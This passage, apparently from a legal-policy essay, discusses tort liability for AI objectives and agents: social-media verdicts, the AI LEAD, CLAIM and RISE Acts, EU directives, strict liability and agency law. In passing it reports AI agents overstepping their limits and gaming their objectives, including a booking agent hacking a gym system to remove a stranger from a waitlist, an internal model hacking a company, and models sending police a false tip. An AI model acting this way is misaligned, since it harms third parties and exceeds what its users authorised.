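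The ruling also leaves a difficulty for claims about objectives. Age checks are easy to separate from what a chatbot says, but a reward for long conversations mainly affects the words the chatbot produces. The claimant would argue that the reward is part of the design, and the maker would argue that the resulting words are expression. Claims about agents should be easier, since an action such as cancelling a reservation is hard to describe as an idea.

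### Platforms built for engagement

The social-media trials concern something closer to a badly chosen objective. According to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, the claimants in the first Los Angeles trial attacked infinite scrolling, autoplay, and recommendation systems that kept selecting material to hold users' attention. Attention is much easier to measure than a teenager's wellbeing, but claimants in these lawsuits generally allege that the companies deliberately encouraged compulsive use. If so, the systems did what the companies wanted, and the case against the companies is stronger than it would be against a developer whose model exploited a flaw in a well-meant reward.

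The product claims never reached the jury because, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, the court held that social media platforms are not products. But in 2023 a federal court in California had allowed product claims over particular functions that it found comparable to tangible property.

The Los Angeles claimant, known as K.G.M., went to trial on a negligence claim instead. In *Christina Arlington Smith vs TikTok Inc* (2025), a November order of the Los Angeles Superior Court, Judge Carolyn Kuhl accepted that Meta could blame the content K.G.M. had viewed. But she found evidence that features drawing users into compulsive viewing had been a substantial factor in the harm.

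On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and had failed to warn users. KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict* puts the damages at $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. Half of the total was punitive. One question on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) was whether a "reasonable platform designer or operator" would have warned of the danger. The question would be close to a reasonable-specifier standard if "platform designer" were replaced with "author of an objective".

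The verdict is not final. Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June and rejected a defence under Section 230, the federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Meta then appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social*, 2026).

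Most of the later cases ended without a verdict. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (2026) reported in August that Meta had settled with 47 states and agreed to add child-safety measures. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) later put Meta's settlements with nearly every state and territory at up to $18 billion. The next two teenagers selected for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district also settled. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, involving two teenagers, began on 28 October. Meta settled with the second teenager two days later, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026) reported on 2 November that Snap, the last defendant, had settled with both. The sums suggest that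 the companies saw these trials as dangerous, but settlements do not establish what a safe design would be.

Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* describes possible designs such as turning autoplay off by default and making recommendations less aggressive for young users. These changes would cost the companies money, because autoplay and aggressive recommendations increase engagement and the space available for advertising. A court applying a risk-utility test would have to decide how much of that lost revenue counts as lost usefulness. A maker may find it awkward to cite users' inability to stop using a feature as evidence of its value.

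### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would settle the product question by classifying AI systems as products. It defines them partly by their ability to make predictions or decisions for "human- or machine-defined objectives". Its definition of "design" includes training, fine-tuning, testing and the choice of training data, so it would almost certainly cover a training reward. The definition also includes unexpected behaviours that are part of the "usual result" of development. A developer could hardly argue that common reward hacking was not part of the design, but might argue this about a behaviour that occurred once in a million tasks.

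A developer would be liable for harm on any of four grounds:

- it failed to take reasonable care in the design;
- it failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- the system did not conform to an express warranty;
- the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The bill adopts the alternative-design test of section 2(b) almost word for word, but attaches it to the first ground. A claimant would therefore have to prove both carelessness and a better design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Two provisions would help claimants. One would let a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause, and the other would require it to treat a system as defective if the system broke a safety rule meant to reduce the risk in question.

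Under the fourth ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. The wording resembles section 402A of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, and the bill provides no test for whether a design meets that standard. If courts applied a consumer expectations test, many claimants would have little reason to rely on the first ground. The bill would also allow compensation for financial and reputational injury and some emotional distress, which negligence law often excludes. For many victims of AI agents, this could matter more than classifying software as a product.

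Anyone who uses an AI system, even privately, is a "deployer" under the bill. Deployers would be liable as developers if they intentionally misused the system or substantially modified it. A modification is substantial only if it changes the system's purpose, function, design or use and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A business that wrote a careless but ordinary system prompt would probably escape this liability, because developers expect their customers to write prompts. The man who asked for a better place on the waitlist probably would too. State negligence law could still apply to both, since the bill overrides only state law that conflicts with it.

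A deployer could also have to pay in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer was before the court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss from the case any deployer that was not liable in its own right. Neither the developer nor the deployer could use a contract to waive a claimant's rights or unreasonably limit its own liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, new lawsuits could cover harm that occurred before enactment. The Senate referred the bill to committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

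### The European directives

European legislators have already decided that software is a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software whether customers use it on a device or through the cloud, and its recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers. The directive does not count information as a product, so Europe may have its own version of the dispute over design and expression. It applies to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

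Under European Union product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider what the public at large may expect and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. The law does not require claimants to prove an alternative design. Its recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by proving that a defect arose after release if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control.

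The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, which in an AI case might include the reward, the system prompt and test results. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose, if the product did not meet a relevant mandatory safety requirement, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

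A further presumption seems well suited to machine learning. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely can ask the court to presume it. The same applies to the causal link between defect and damage. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions.

They also have a state-of-the-art defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Its own ignorance is irrelevant. Researchers have described specification gaming for years, so a manufacturer could not plausibly claim that the general problem was unknown and would have to argue that the particular defect was undiscoverable. If the manufacturer still controlled the system through updates, the court could also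 consider knowledge that emerged after launch.

The main limitation is the kind of damage the directive covers. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. Companies cannot claim, and purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The displaced gym customer would therefore get nothing under the directive, even if the agent was defective.

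A separate AI Liability Directive would have addressed part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) discussed the consequences the following month. The directive would have covered fault-based claims, including claims by companies and claims for losses that only national law recognises. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output.

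That presumption could have helped claimants against someone who wrote a careless objective but sold no product. Even if a claimant proves that a business should have put a limit in its system prompt, they may find it very hard to prove that the agent would have obeyed it. Without the proposal, claimants have to rely on national rules of proof, which vary.

### Objectives that nobody sells

A user's one-off instruction is not a product. The man who wanted a better place in the queue did not sell his request to anyone, so product liability is little help in deciding whether he should have worded it differently. Supporters of the design approach can answer that makers should design for the instructions people are likely to give, because an agent that is safe only when users specify everything is not safe for ordinary customers. The European directive takes account of reasonably foreseeable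 use, including some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.

This is a good answer for short, ordinary requests. The complaint in *Garcia* also alleged that characters users created by supplying a name and description still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. The answer is weaker when a user ignores a clear warning or orders something reckless, because a claim against the maker would then leave out much of what went wrong.

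Product liability is harder to apply to internal models, such as the OpenAI one that hacked another company, because nobody sells or distributes them. The European rules partly avoid this problem. They cover manufacturers that develop products for their own use, and they apply when a product is first used commercially in the Union, even if nobody has sold it. But a hacked company still could not claim, because only individuals can. The AI LEAD Act also defines developers to include those who build systems for their own use, but its design tests refer to the time of "sale or distribution", which a court could read as excluding a model that was never sold or distributed.

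### Negligence under another name

The claim that diligence matters less is hard to reconcile with section 2(b), which depends on "foreseeable" risks and a "reasonable" alternative. Its comparison of costs and benefits resembles the Hand formula. The booking company that should have paid $20,000 a year for approval of reservation changes would probably fail both tests for the same reason. The AI LEAD Act goes further by applying the alternative-design test to a claim about reasonable care. K.G.M. lost her product claims but won $6 million for negligent design.

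The two approaches can still produce different results. Suppose a developer pays for a year of outside testing, takes advice on whether to add a confirmation step, and honestly but wrongly concludes that the step would drive customers away. A jury might find that the developer took reasonable care. Under section 2(b), the jury would compare the agent sold with one that had the confirmation step, and the developer could be liable despite the testing. A retailer that had no part in the design could also be liable.

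A careless developer whose agent was as safe as any feasible alternative would not be liable under section 2(b). A negligence claim would probably fail too, because more care would not have prevented the injury. Both claims would also usually fail if nobody could have foreseen the particular kind of reward hacking. Product liability differs more from negligence under the consumer-expectations test and the European directive, where a claimant can win without proving that the developer was careless or that a better reward existed.

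## The case for replacing the question of care

Negligence law and most American design-defect law both depend on whether the people behind a system could reasonably have done better. Two groups of lawyers and legislators would prefer that courts not have to decide this. One wants AI developers to pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were. The other wants to shield developers or users from some claims, because it expects open-ended liability to keep useful products off the market. Both groups doubt whether a jury can tell a careful objective from a careless one.

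### Liability without carelessness

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that developers of the most advanced AI should be liable on the same terms as people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite. A tiger's keeper has to pay if it bites a neighbour, even if the cage was good, and a builder has to pay if rubble from blasting hits a passer-by. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous, meaning that they are uncommon and create large risks to others even when everyone involved takes care. Weil thinks courts could extend the existing doctrine to AI, or state legislatures could tell them to.

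His first reason concerns what an injured person must prove to win a negligence claim. They have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, deciding not to build the system does not count as such a precaution, which leaves a gap when nobody knows how to build it safely. Researchers cannot yet write a training reward that reliably rules out specification gaming. A developer could therefore follow every good practice in the industry, release a model that games its reward in a harmful way, and owe the victims no compensation.

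This argument is strong for training rewards but much weaker for system prompts. Whoever configured a booking agent could have added a line to its prompt about other people's reservations and tested it, and a claimant can point that out without solving a research problem.

Campaigners have turned the tiger comparison into draft legislation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would treat frontier AI as an "ultra-hazardous activity" and make its developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In its summary of the bill, the institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few laboratories hold the evidence about design and training. That is true, but it does not by itself require strict liability, because the European Union's disclosure orders and presumptions address the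 same problem, as would Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a model's behaviour. Weil's gap is harder to close that way, because full disclosure might only show that the developer did what every other careful developer did.

The traditional doctrine is also of limited use for everyday agents because it covers only physical harm and uncommon activities. It would not help a gym customer who lost a place in a queue, since that harm isn't physical. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but so many people write prompts that a court would struggle to call prompting abnormal.

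### The scale of an activity

Weil's next argument is about how much people engage in an activity. A court deciding a negligence case asks whether a company ran its agent carefully, but usually not whether it should have run the agent a hundred times less often.

Suppose the invented booking company has added both worthwhile precautions, the written limit and the approval of booking changes. It still has about $15,000 of expected losses a year across 200,000 tasks, or 7.5 cents a task. If it grows to 20 million tasks a year with the same precautions, the expected losses grow to $1.5 million a year, with fifty people injured. The company still owes them nothing in negligence, because it has been careful.

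Suppose that some of these tasks earn the company only 5 cents each. Under negligence, it has good reason to keep doing them. Under strict liability, it loses money on them, so it must raise its price by at least 2.5 cents, find a cheaper way to avoid the harm, or stop doing them.

Strict liability would also encourage precautions that outsiders don't know about. Suppose one of the company's engineers knows of a $5,000 change that would prevent $9,000 of the remaining losses. The Hand formula requires the change, but a claimant can rely on it only after discovering that it exists. A company that pays for all its accidents has a reason to make the change anyway. Ramakrishnan sees a danger that negligence discourages companies from investigating their own failures. Strict liability would reduce this danger because victims would not need to prove fault, but companies would still have some reason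 not to investigate, since the findings might help a victim prove what caused an injury.

### Harm too large to compensate

Neither rule works properly if the defendant cannot pay. The damages from an AI catastrophe could bankrupt the responsible company and exceed the limit of any insurance policy, and in the worst cases no working court would be left to hear the claim. A developer that expects to pay only for accidents it can survive will take too little care to prevent larger ones.

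Weil would deal with this through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When a system causes a smaller accident related to a catastrophic risk, the developer would also pay for part of that risk, even though the catastrophe may never happen.

Suppose a deployment has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a related $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million. If the developer pays only when the smaller accident happens, the punitive award would have to be $1 billion, 100 times the expected loss, to make the developer bear that loss.

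However, that award would be too high if the smaller accident is much easier to prevent than the disaster. Suppose the best available precaution halves the chance of the accident but cuts the chance of the disaster by only a tenth, and that this reduction in disaster risk is worth $1 million. With a $1 billion award, the precaution would save the developer $5 million in expected punitive damages, five times what it contributes to preventing the disaster. An award of $200 million gives the right incentive, because halving the accident risk then saves exactly $1 million. Weil wants the formula to give heavy weight to how much precautions reduce disaster risk relative to accident risk, a ratio economists call an elasticity. Otherwise developers might game the liability rule by spending their money on preventing the small accidents that serve as warnings, without reducing the risk of disaster.

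The proposal has two serious weaknesses. First, Weil accepts that it can deter only disasters that come with smaller, more likely accidents of the same kind. If no such accidents happen first, there are no lawsuits. Second, someone has to estimate the probabilities. The example is easy to calculate because its probabilities are invented, but in a real court, experts would disagree about them by factors of a thousand.

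Existing law is also an obstacle. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for calculating them from injuries that have not occurred. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The $200 million award would be four times the compensation, but the $1 billion award would be twenty times. Weil thinks the change would probably need legislation, which could also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Developers would need this insurance before training a model as well as before releasing it. Insurers would then also have reason to ask what a training reward leaves out.

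Careless developers already face some risk of liability for disasters. A 2024 RAND primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, found that developers who skip industry-leading safety practices could substantially increase their liability. It also found considerable uncertainty about liability for harm from third parties' misuse, which states might treat differently. This only partly answers Weil, whose main concern is developers who follow the leading practices when those practices are not good enough.

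### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service, 2026, *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable*). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their AI agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It proposes strict liability, since developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

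A developer facing such a claim could not defend itself by showing that its reward was as good as anyone knew how to make it. The focus on third parties also suits agents, since the person on the gym waitlist had not bought the agent, agreed to its terms or given it a task. Such a person would still need to show a loss that the law counts as harm.

Other legislators would keep the question of care. Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A claimant would have to argue about what limits were reasonable, which Trahan's draft would avoid. Even the Hawley–Murphy approach has Republican opponents. Hawley's call for new AI rules at a Senate hearing on 30 September set him against much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability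 for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan's main economic objection to strict liability is that AI developers do not keep most of the value they create. If they have to pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, they may withdraw products that do more good than harm.

Suppose that each year a diagnostic tool earns its developer $2 million, gives patients $10 million in benefits beyond what anyone pays for it, and causes $3 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society is $9 million a year better off with the tool. Under strict liability, the developer loses $1 million a year and shuts the tool down. Under negligence, the developer keeps it running, and the injured patients bear the $3 million.

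Weil's reasoning suggests an answer, though he has not addressed it to Ramakrishnan directly. If a product's benefits spill over to the public, the public can pay for them. A subsidy of a little over $1 million would keep the tool available while its developer compensated the people it hurt. Negligence law also subsidizes the tool, but it does so by leaving the patients who happen to be misdiagnosed to bear their own losses.

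That answer is good in principle, but a court can impose strict liability next year, while no legislature has a matching subsidy ready or a reliable way to calculate one. Which side is more persuasive depends on the harm. Ramakrishnan's fear of losing a useful product seems realistic when the product's failures are small and scattered. It is much less convincing for a model that might cause a catastrophe, because the uncompensated harm could easily exceed the uncompensated benefits. A rule confined to catastrophes, like the Future of Life Institute's, is therefore easier to defend than one that covers every agent.

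Ramakrishnan calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects as a way of governing frontier AI, but his reply is not a case for leaving developers alone either. He wants regulators to act before anyone is hurt.

Some defenders of strict liability would not decide the matter by these sums. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that even reasonable people can wrong others. On this account, tort law exists to support genuine care between members of a community, and a person who hands dealings with others to a tool that cannot care, whether dynamite or AI, has wronged anyone the tool hurts. Writing an objective for an agent is this kind of delegation, so the quality of the wording would hardly matter. The argument would apply as readily to Andrew, who only wanted a gym class, as to the company that trained his agent. It needs some limit, because otherwise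 it would also cover a person who sets a timer on a garden sprinkler.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors their products make when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use them to serve clients. According to NBC News, her office argued that existing rules discourage innovation by "exposing developers to unbounded legal risk" even when trained people use the tools. The professionals would keep their ordinary duties to their clients. The bill does not cover self-driving vehicles, and it would not protect developers who act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct.

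To qualify for the immunity, the developer must publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a model specification, which sets out how it intends the model to behave. It must also tell professionals about known limitations and failures, and keep these documents up to date. It may leave out trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify doing so.

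For a developer, this would reverse the legal effect of publishing an objective. At present, claimants can quote a published specification when a model departs from it. Under the RISE Act, the same document would help the developer avoid liability. A hospital could read the specification before buying and notice, for instance, that it doesn't cover drug interactions. Researchers and rivals could notice such gaps too. But the bill doesn't require the disclosed specification to be good, so a developer that documented a foolish omission could keep its immunity unless the omission was reckless.

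The bill also relies on the professional to catch errors the developer missed. Selbst's objection to negligence is stronger here, because a patient whose doctor could not have spotted the error could not sue the developer either.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes this general type of immunity as a "carrot" for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices. In principle, a company with less to fear from lawsuits can be more open about its failures. Whether the exchange is a good one depends on what the public gets in return. An outside audit that could stop a release would be far more valuable than a document the developer writes about itself.

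### Dean Ball and the history of innovation

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, bases his caution on the history of technology. In *How Should AI Liability Work*, a series in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that American innovation has depended heavily on where liability falls, and that innovative technologies have often been the ones with limited exposure to tort claims. Websites, which Section 230 protects, are an example.

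Small aircraft provide some evidence that liability can reduce production. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, while their liability costs rose steeply. Congress then barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old, and production partly recovered. But fuel prices, recessions and a large stock of second-hand aircraft also hurt sales, so it is unclear how much of the decline liability caused. Ball's broader pattern is also ambiguous, since some technologies may have faced few lawsuits because they injured few people. This was mostly true of software until it began to act for its users.

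Ball would keep some liability for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal statute that would require transparency from frontier developers and "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of holding them accountable. It would also create a three-year "national learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations. Separately, Ball has suggested that developers certified by an approved private body should be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. A court would then check the certificate instead of assessing the developer's precautions itself. That would be quicker and more predictable, but the standard would be only as demanding as the certifier, which would depend on developers for its income.

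Other proposals would protect the user. Pearson (2026), a student comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, recommends a "negligence shield" for end users, arguing that AI models are too complex, unpredictable and quick to change for the usual rules to work. The shield is sensible for someone who asks for a gym class, but harder to accept for a company that gives an agent access to thousands of customers' accounts, although that company may also count as a user of somebody else's model. A legislature that combined a broad user shield with a broad developer immunity would leave many victims with nobody to sue.

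Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, reject both a uniform liability rule and general immunity. They think protection modelled on Section 230 would usually be unworkable, and would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm. Their approach fits the evidence better than either camp's broadest claims, but it would add a preliminary dispute over which category an agent belongs to.

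### Contracts and insurance

People who want to limit tort liability often expect contracts to serve part of its purpose. A business that buys an agent can negotiate over who pays when the agent oversteps, and it may know better than a judge which limits are worth having. It can demand a warranty that the agent will not alter third parties' records, or accept the risk for a lower price.

This works reasonably well between two large companies. The Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto small firms that can't test or fix the underlying model. No contract between a developer and its customer binds the stranger whose booking disappears. If tort law gives that stranger no claim, neither company has much reason to bargain over the loss.

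Insurance can fill some of the gap. A victim's health or property policy may pay regardless of fault, and a deployer's insurer can charge less for an agent that asks before it cancels anything. But an insurer that expects its customers to be immune from liability has little reason to offer that discount. Strict liability creates a different problem, because insurers need to estimate how often claims will arise. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard-form exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies, so a small deployer may have no cover for the harm its agent is most likely to cause.

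### The White House position

The Trump administration's view in autumn 2026 fits neither camp. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Bessent told Congress in September that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that would be strict liability. But relying on existing law mostly means relying on negligence, with product liability where courts will apply it.

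The administration's emphasis had changed since the spring. The Fulcrum describes an earlier federal framework under which developers would not be held responsible for third parties' misuse and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing. The warning specified no penalty, and a task force's statement does not give victims a right to sue.

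Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might not be strong enough for this role. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it remained unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Stanciuc reports a more specific complaint from Weil, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If Weil is right, relying on existing law would do little for the victims of such an agent.

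### One company under each rule

The table compares these positions as applied to the booking company. The comparison is based on the assumptions that the law recognises the victims' losses, that all the victims sue, that the company knows its failure rate, and that outsiders never learn of the engineer's $5,000 change. The RISE Act would not apply, because the company's customers are not professionals serving clients, so the last row shows a hypothetical immunity, similar to the Act's, for consumer agents.

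| Rule | What the company has a legal reason to do | Yearly spending on precautions | Yearly losses that remain, and who bears them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Write the limit, test it, and require approval for booking changes | $60,000 | $15,000, borne by victims |
| Strict liability | All of that, plus the engineer's change; drop or reprice tasks that cost strangers more than they earn | $65,000 | $6,000 or less, borne by the company |
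| Immunity for disclosure | Publish its instructions to the agent and the failures it knows about | None beyond the cost of publishing | Up to $300,000, borne by victims |

The last row is a worst case, because customers who read the disclosures might insist on the limit, and a company that knew its agent was cancelling strangers' bookings and did nothing might be reckless. Still, the rule in that row is the only one of the three under which a company could safely leave out the written limit.

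A company would word an AI's objective in almost the same way under strict liability as under negligence. The rules differ in who pays for harm the wording fails to prevent, and in how many tasks the company should run. Both deter less when some victims don't sue. If only a third sue, approving booking changes still costs $20,000 but saves the company at most $15,000 in damages, so neither rule gives it a financial reason to keep the step. Courts have traditionally used punitive damages to correct for this, which is less speculative than using them to charge for disasters that have not happened.

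The comparison is different for a user who writes the objective. Trahan's draft and the Future of Life Institute's bill both focus on developers, and Pearson's shield would protect users outright. None of them would give Andrew a reason to add "without touching anyone else's booking" to his request. A negligence rule might, although he is unlikely to have sought legal advice before trying to book a gym class.

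## The case for judging the system's conduct instead of the instruction

Someone who asks a human assistant to get them into a gym class does not add "without touching anyone else's booking", and few people would call the omission careless, because a competent assistant already knows this. If the same is true of software, Andrew's request was good enough, and the fault in the fitness-class case lies in how the agent carried it out. The summary in Sharma (2026), *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, reflects this view by stating that the agent removed another person from the waitlist although its user had never asked it to.

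Supporters of this view accept that instructions are incomplete but consider this normal. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that anticipating every scenario would be impossibly costly, and liken giving an AI agent a task to designing a job for an employee, where the job description also leaves out a great deal.

### Limits that nobody has to write down

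Lawyers, brokers and other human agents often get only short instructions from the person they act for, called the principal, so the law of agency has long had rules for filling the gaps. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies ideas from agency law to software, using the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Under the Restatement, an agent may do what the principal asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. The agent must interpret the instructions reasonably, infer what the principal wants and sometimes ask for clarification. A duty of loyalty also forbids the agent from exploiting gaps in the instructions for its own benefit, so the principal does not have to spell out every prohibition.

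Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent would fill in those details and would understand that fraud was excluded. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to ask. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws, which would rule out most hacking even if the prompt didn't mention it.

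A duty of loyalty would have done little for the stranger on the waitlist, because an agent owes that duty to its principal, and the gym agent served Andrew too well. Kolt warns that an agent devoted to one user's goals may harm everyone else.

Reading unwritten limits into a request also changes who is likely to pay damages. If Andrew's request excluded tampering with other people's bookings, the agent acted without his authority. That gives him a good defence, so the displaced customer needs to sue someone else.

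### When a principal pays for an agent's wrong

A principal is liable for a wrong that the agent had actual authority to commit, or that the principal approved afterwards. A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. An employer can be vicariously liable even for a wrong it did not authorise.

Courts limit vicarious liability in two main ways. The first is the control test, under which a worker is an employee if the principal controls how the work is done, and an independent contractor if the principal specifies only the result. A homeowner who hires a roofer as an independent contractor is usually not liable if the roofer drops a tile on a passer-by. The second limit depends on how far an employee departs from the job. If a delivery driver crashes on the way to get coffee, the employer is still liable because the trip is only a detour.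 If the driver takes the van to another city to visit a friend, the employer is not liable because the trip is a "frolic", a term from the English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834).

| If a court treated the gym agent as | Andrew's position | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| An employee doing its job | Liable, however careful his request was | He had little control over how the agent worked |
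| An employee on a frolic | Not liable | The agent had no private purpose to pursue |
| An independent contractor | Usually not liable, unless he chose or supervised it carelessly | A human contractor could pay the victim |

Specification gaming does not fit well within the legal concept of a frolic, which takes an employee outside the scope of employment. Under the Restatement, employees leave that scope when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An agent that cancels a stranger's place to move its user up the queue is still serving the user's purpose, though by excessive means. Similarly, courts often hold a nightclub liable when its bouncer injures a customer while clearing the doorway.

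### Standards for an agent without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when software did the act. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to handle this. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care, where the law would otherwise require proof that a human acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care, as it does of trustees, the same standard would apply when software does the work, because people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

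Supporters of this approach argue that the law requires proof of a person's mental state mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to prove that the speaker had some understanding that the statements were threatening, because fear of punishment might otherwise deter lawful speech. This concern does not apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and cannot fear punishment.

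The threat of liability can still deter the company that runs the software, which might block truthful answers that users want. Ayres and Balkin reply that First Amendment protection is generally the same whether a court considers the speaker's rights or the listener's, and that a test of subjective intention makes no sense for a program that has no intentions. This is a good reason to abandon the intention test for AI, but it does not show that negligence strikes the right balance for listeners.

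The proposal would help in one of Ramakrishnan's examples of a wrong with no remedy, where an AI sales agent defrauds a customer. The customer would have to prove that the people behind the agent were careless, but not that any of them meant to deceive. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a more selective approach, proposing factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

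Ayres and Balkin describe AI programs as agents but do not always judge them as they would a person. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to someone, they compare it to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a chatbot does not research a story before publishing. They would also expect users to take care with their prompts. Their objective standard therefore applies mostly to what people did before the harmful output appeared.

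### The reasonable computer

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) makes a more literal comparison with a person, using self-driving cars as its main example. Abbott worries that holding suppliers strictly liable for accidents, when a human driver would be liable only if negligent, discourages the use of safer machines. Abbott therefore proposes that a supplier be liable only for negligence if it proves that its computer is safer on average than a reasonable person. The court would judge the computer's act and ignore how carefully anyone had designed it. If a carmaker predicted one death per 200 million miles and claimants showed that the true rate was one per 50 million, the carmaker would again be strictly liable.

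For the booking agent, a court would ask whether a reasonable person told to find a place in a class would have cancelled a stranger's reservation. A reasonable person would not have, so the supplier would lose even if it had spent a year on testing. This test is harsher than ordinary negligence, where the testing would count in the supplier's favour. But if the agent confused two members with the same name, as a careful person might, the supplier could escape liability even though a cheap software check would have prevented the error.

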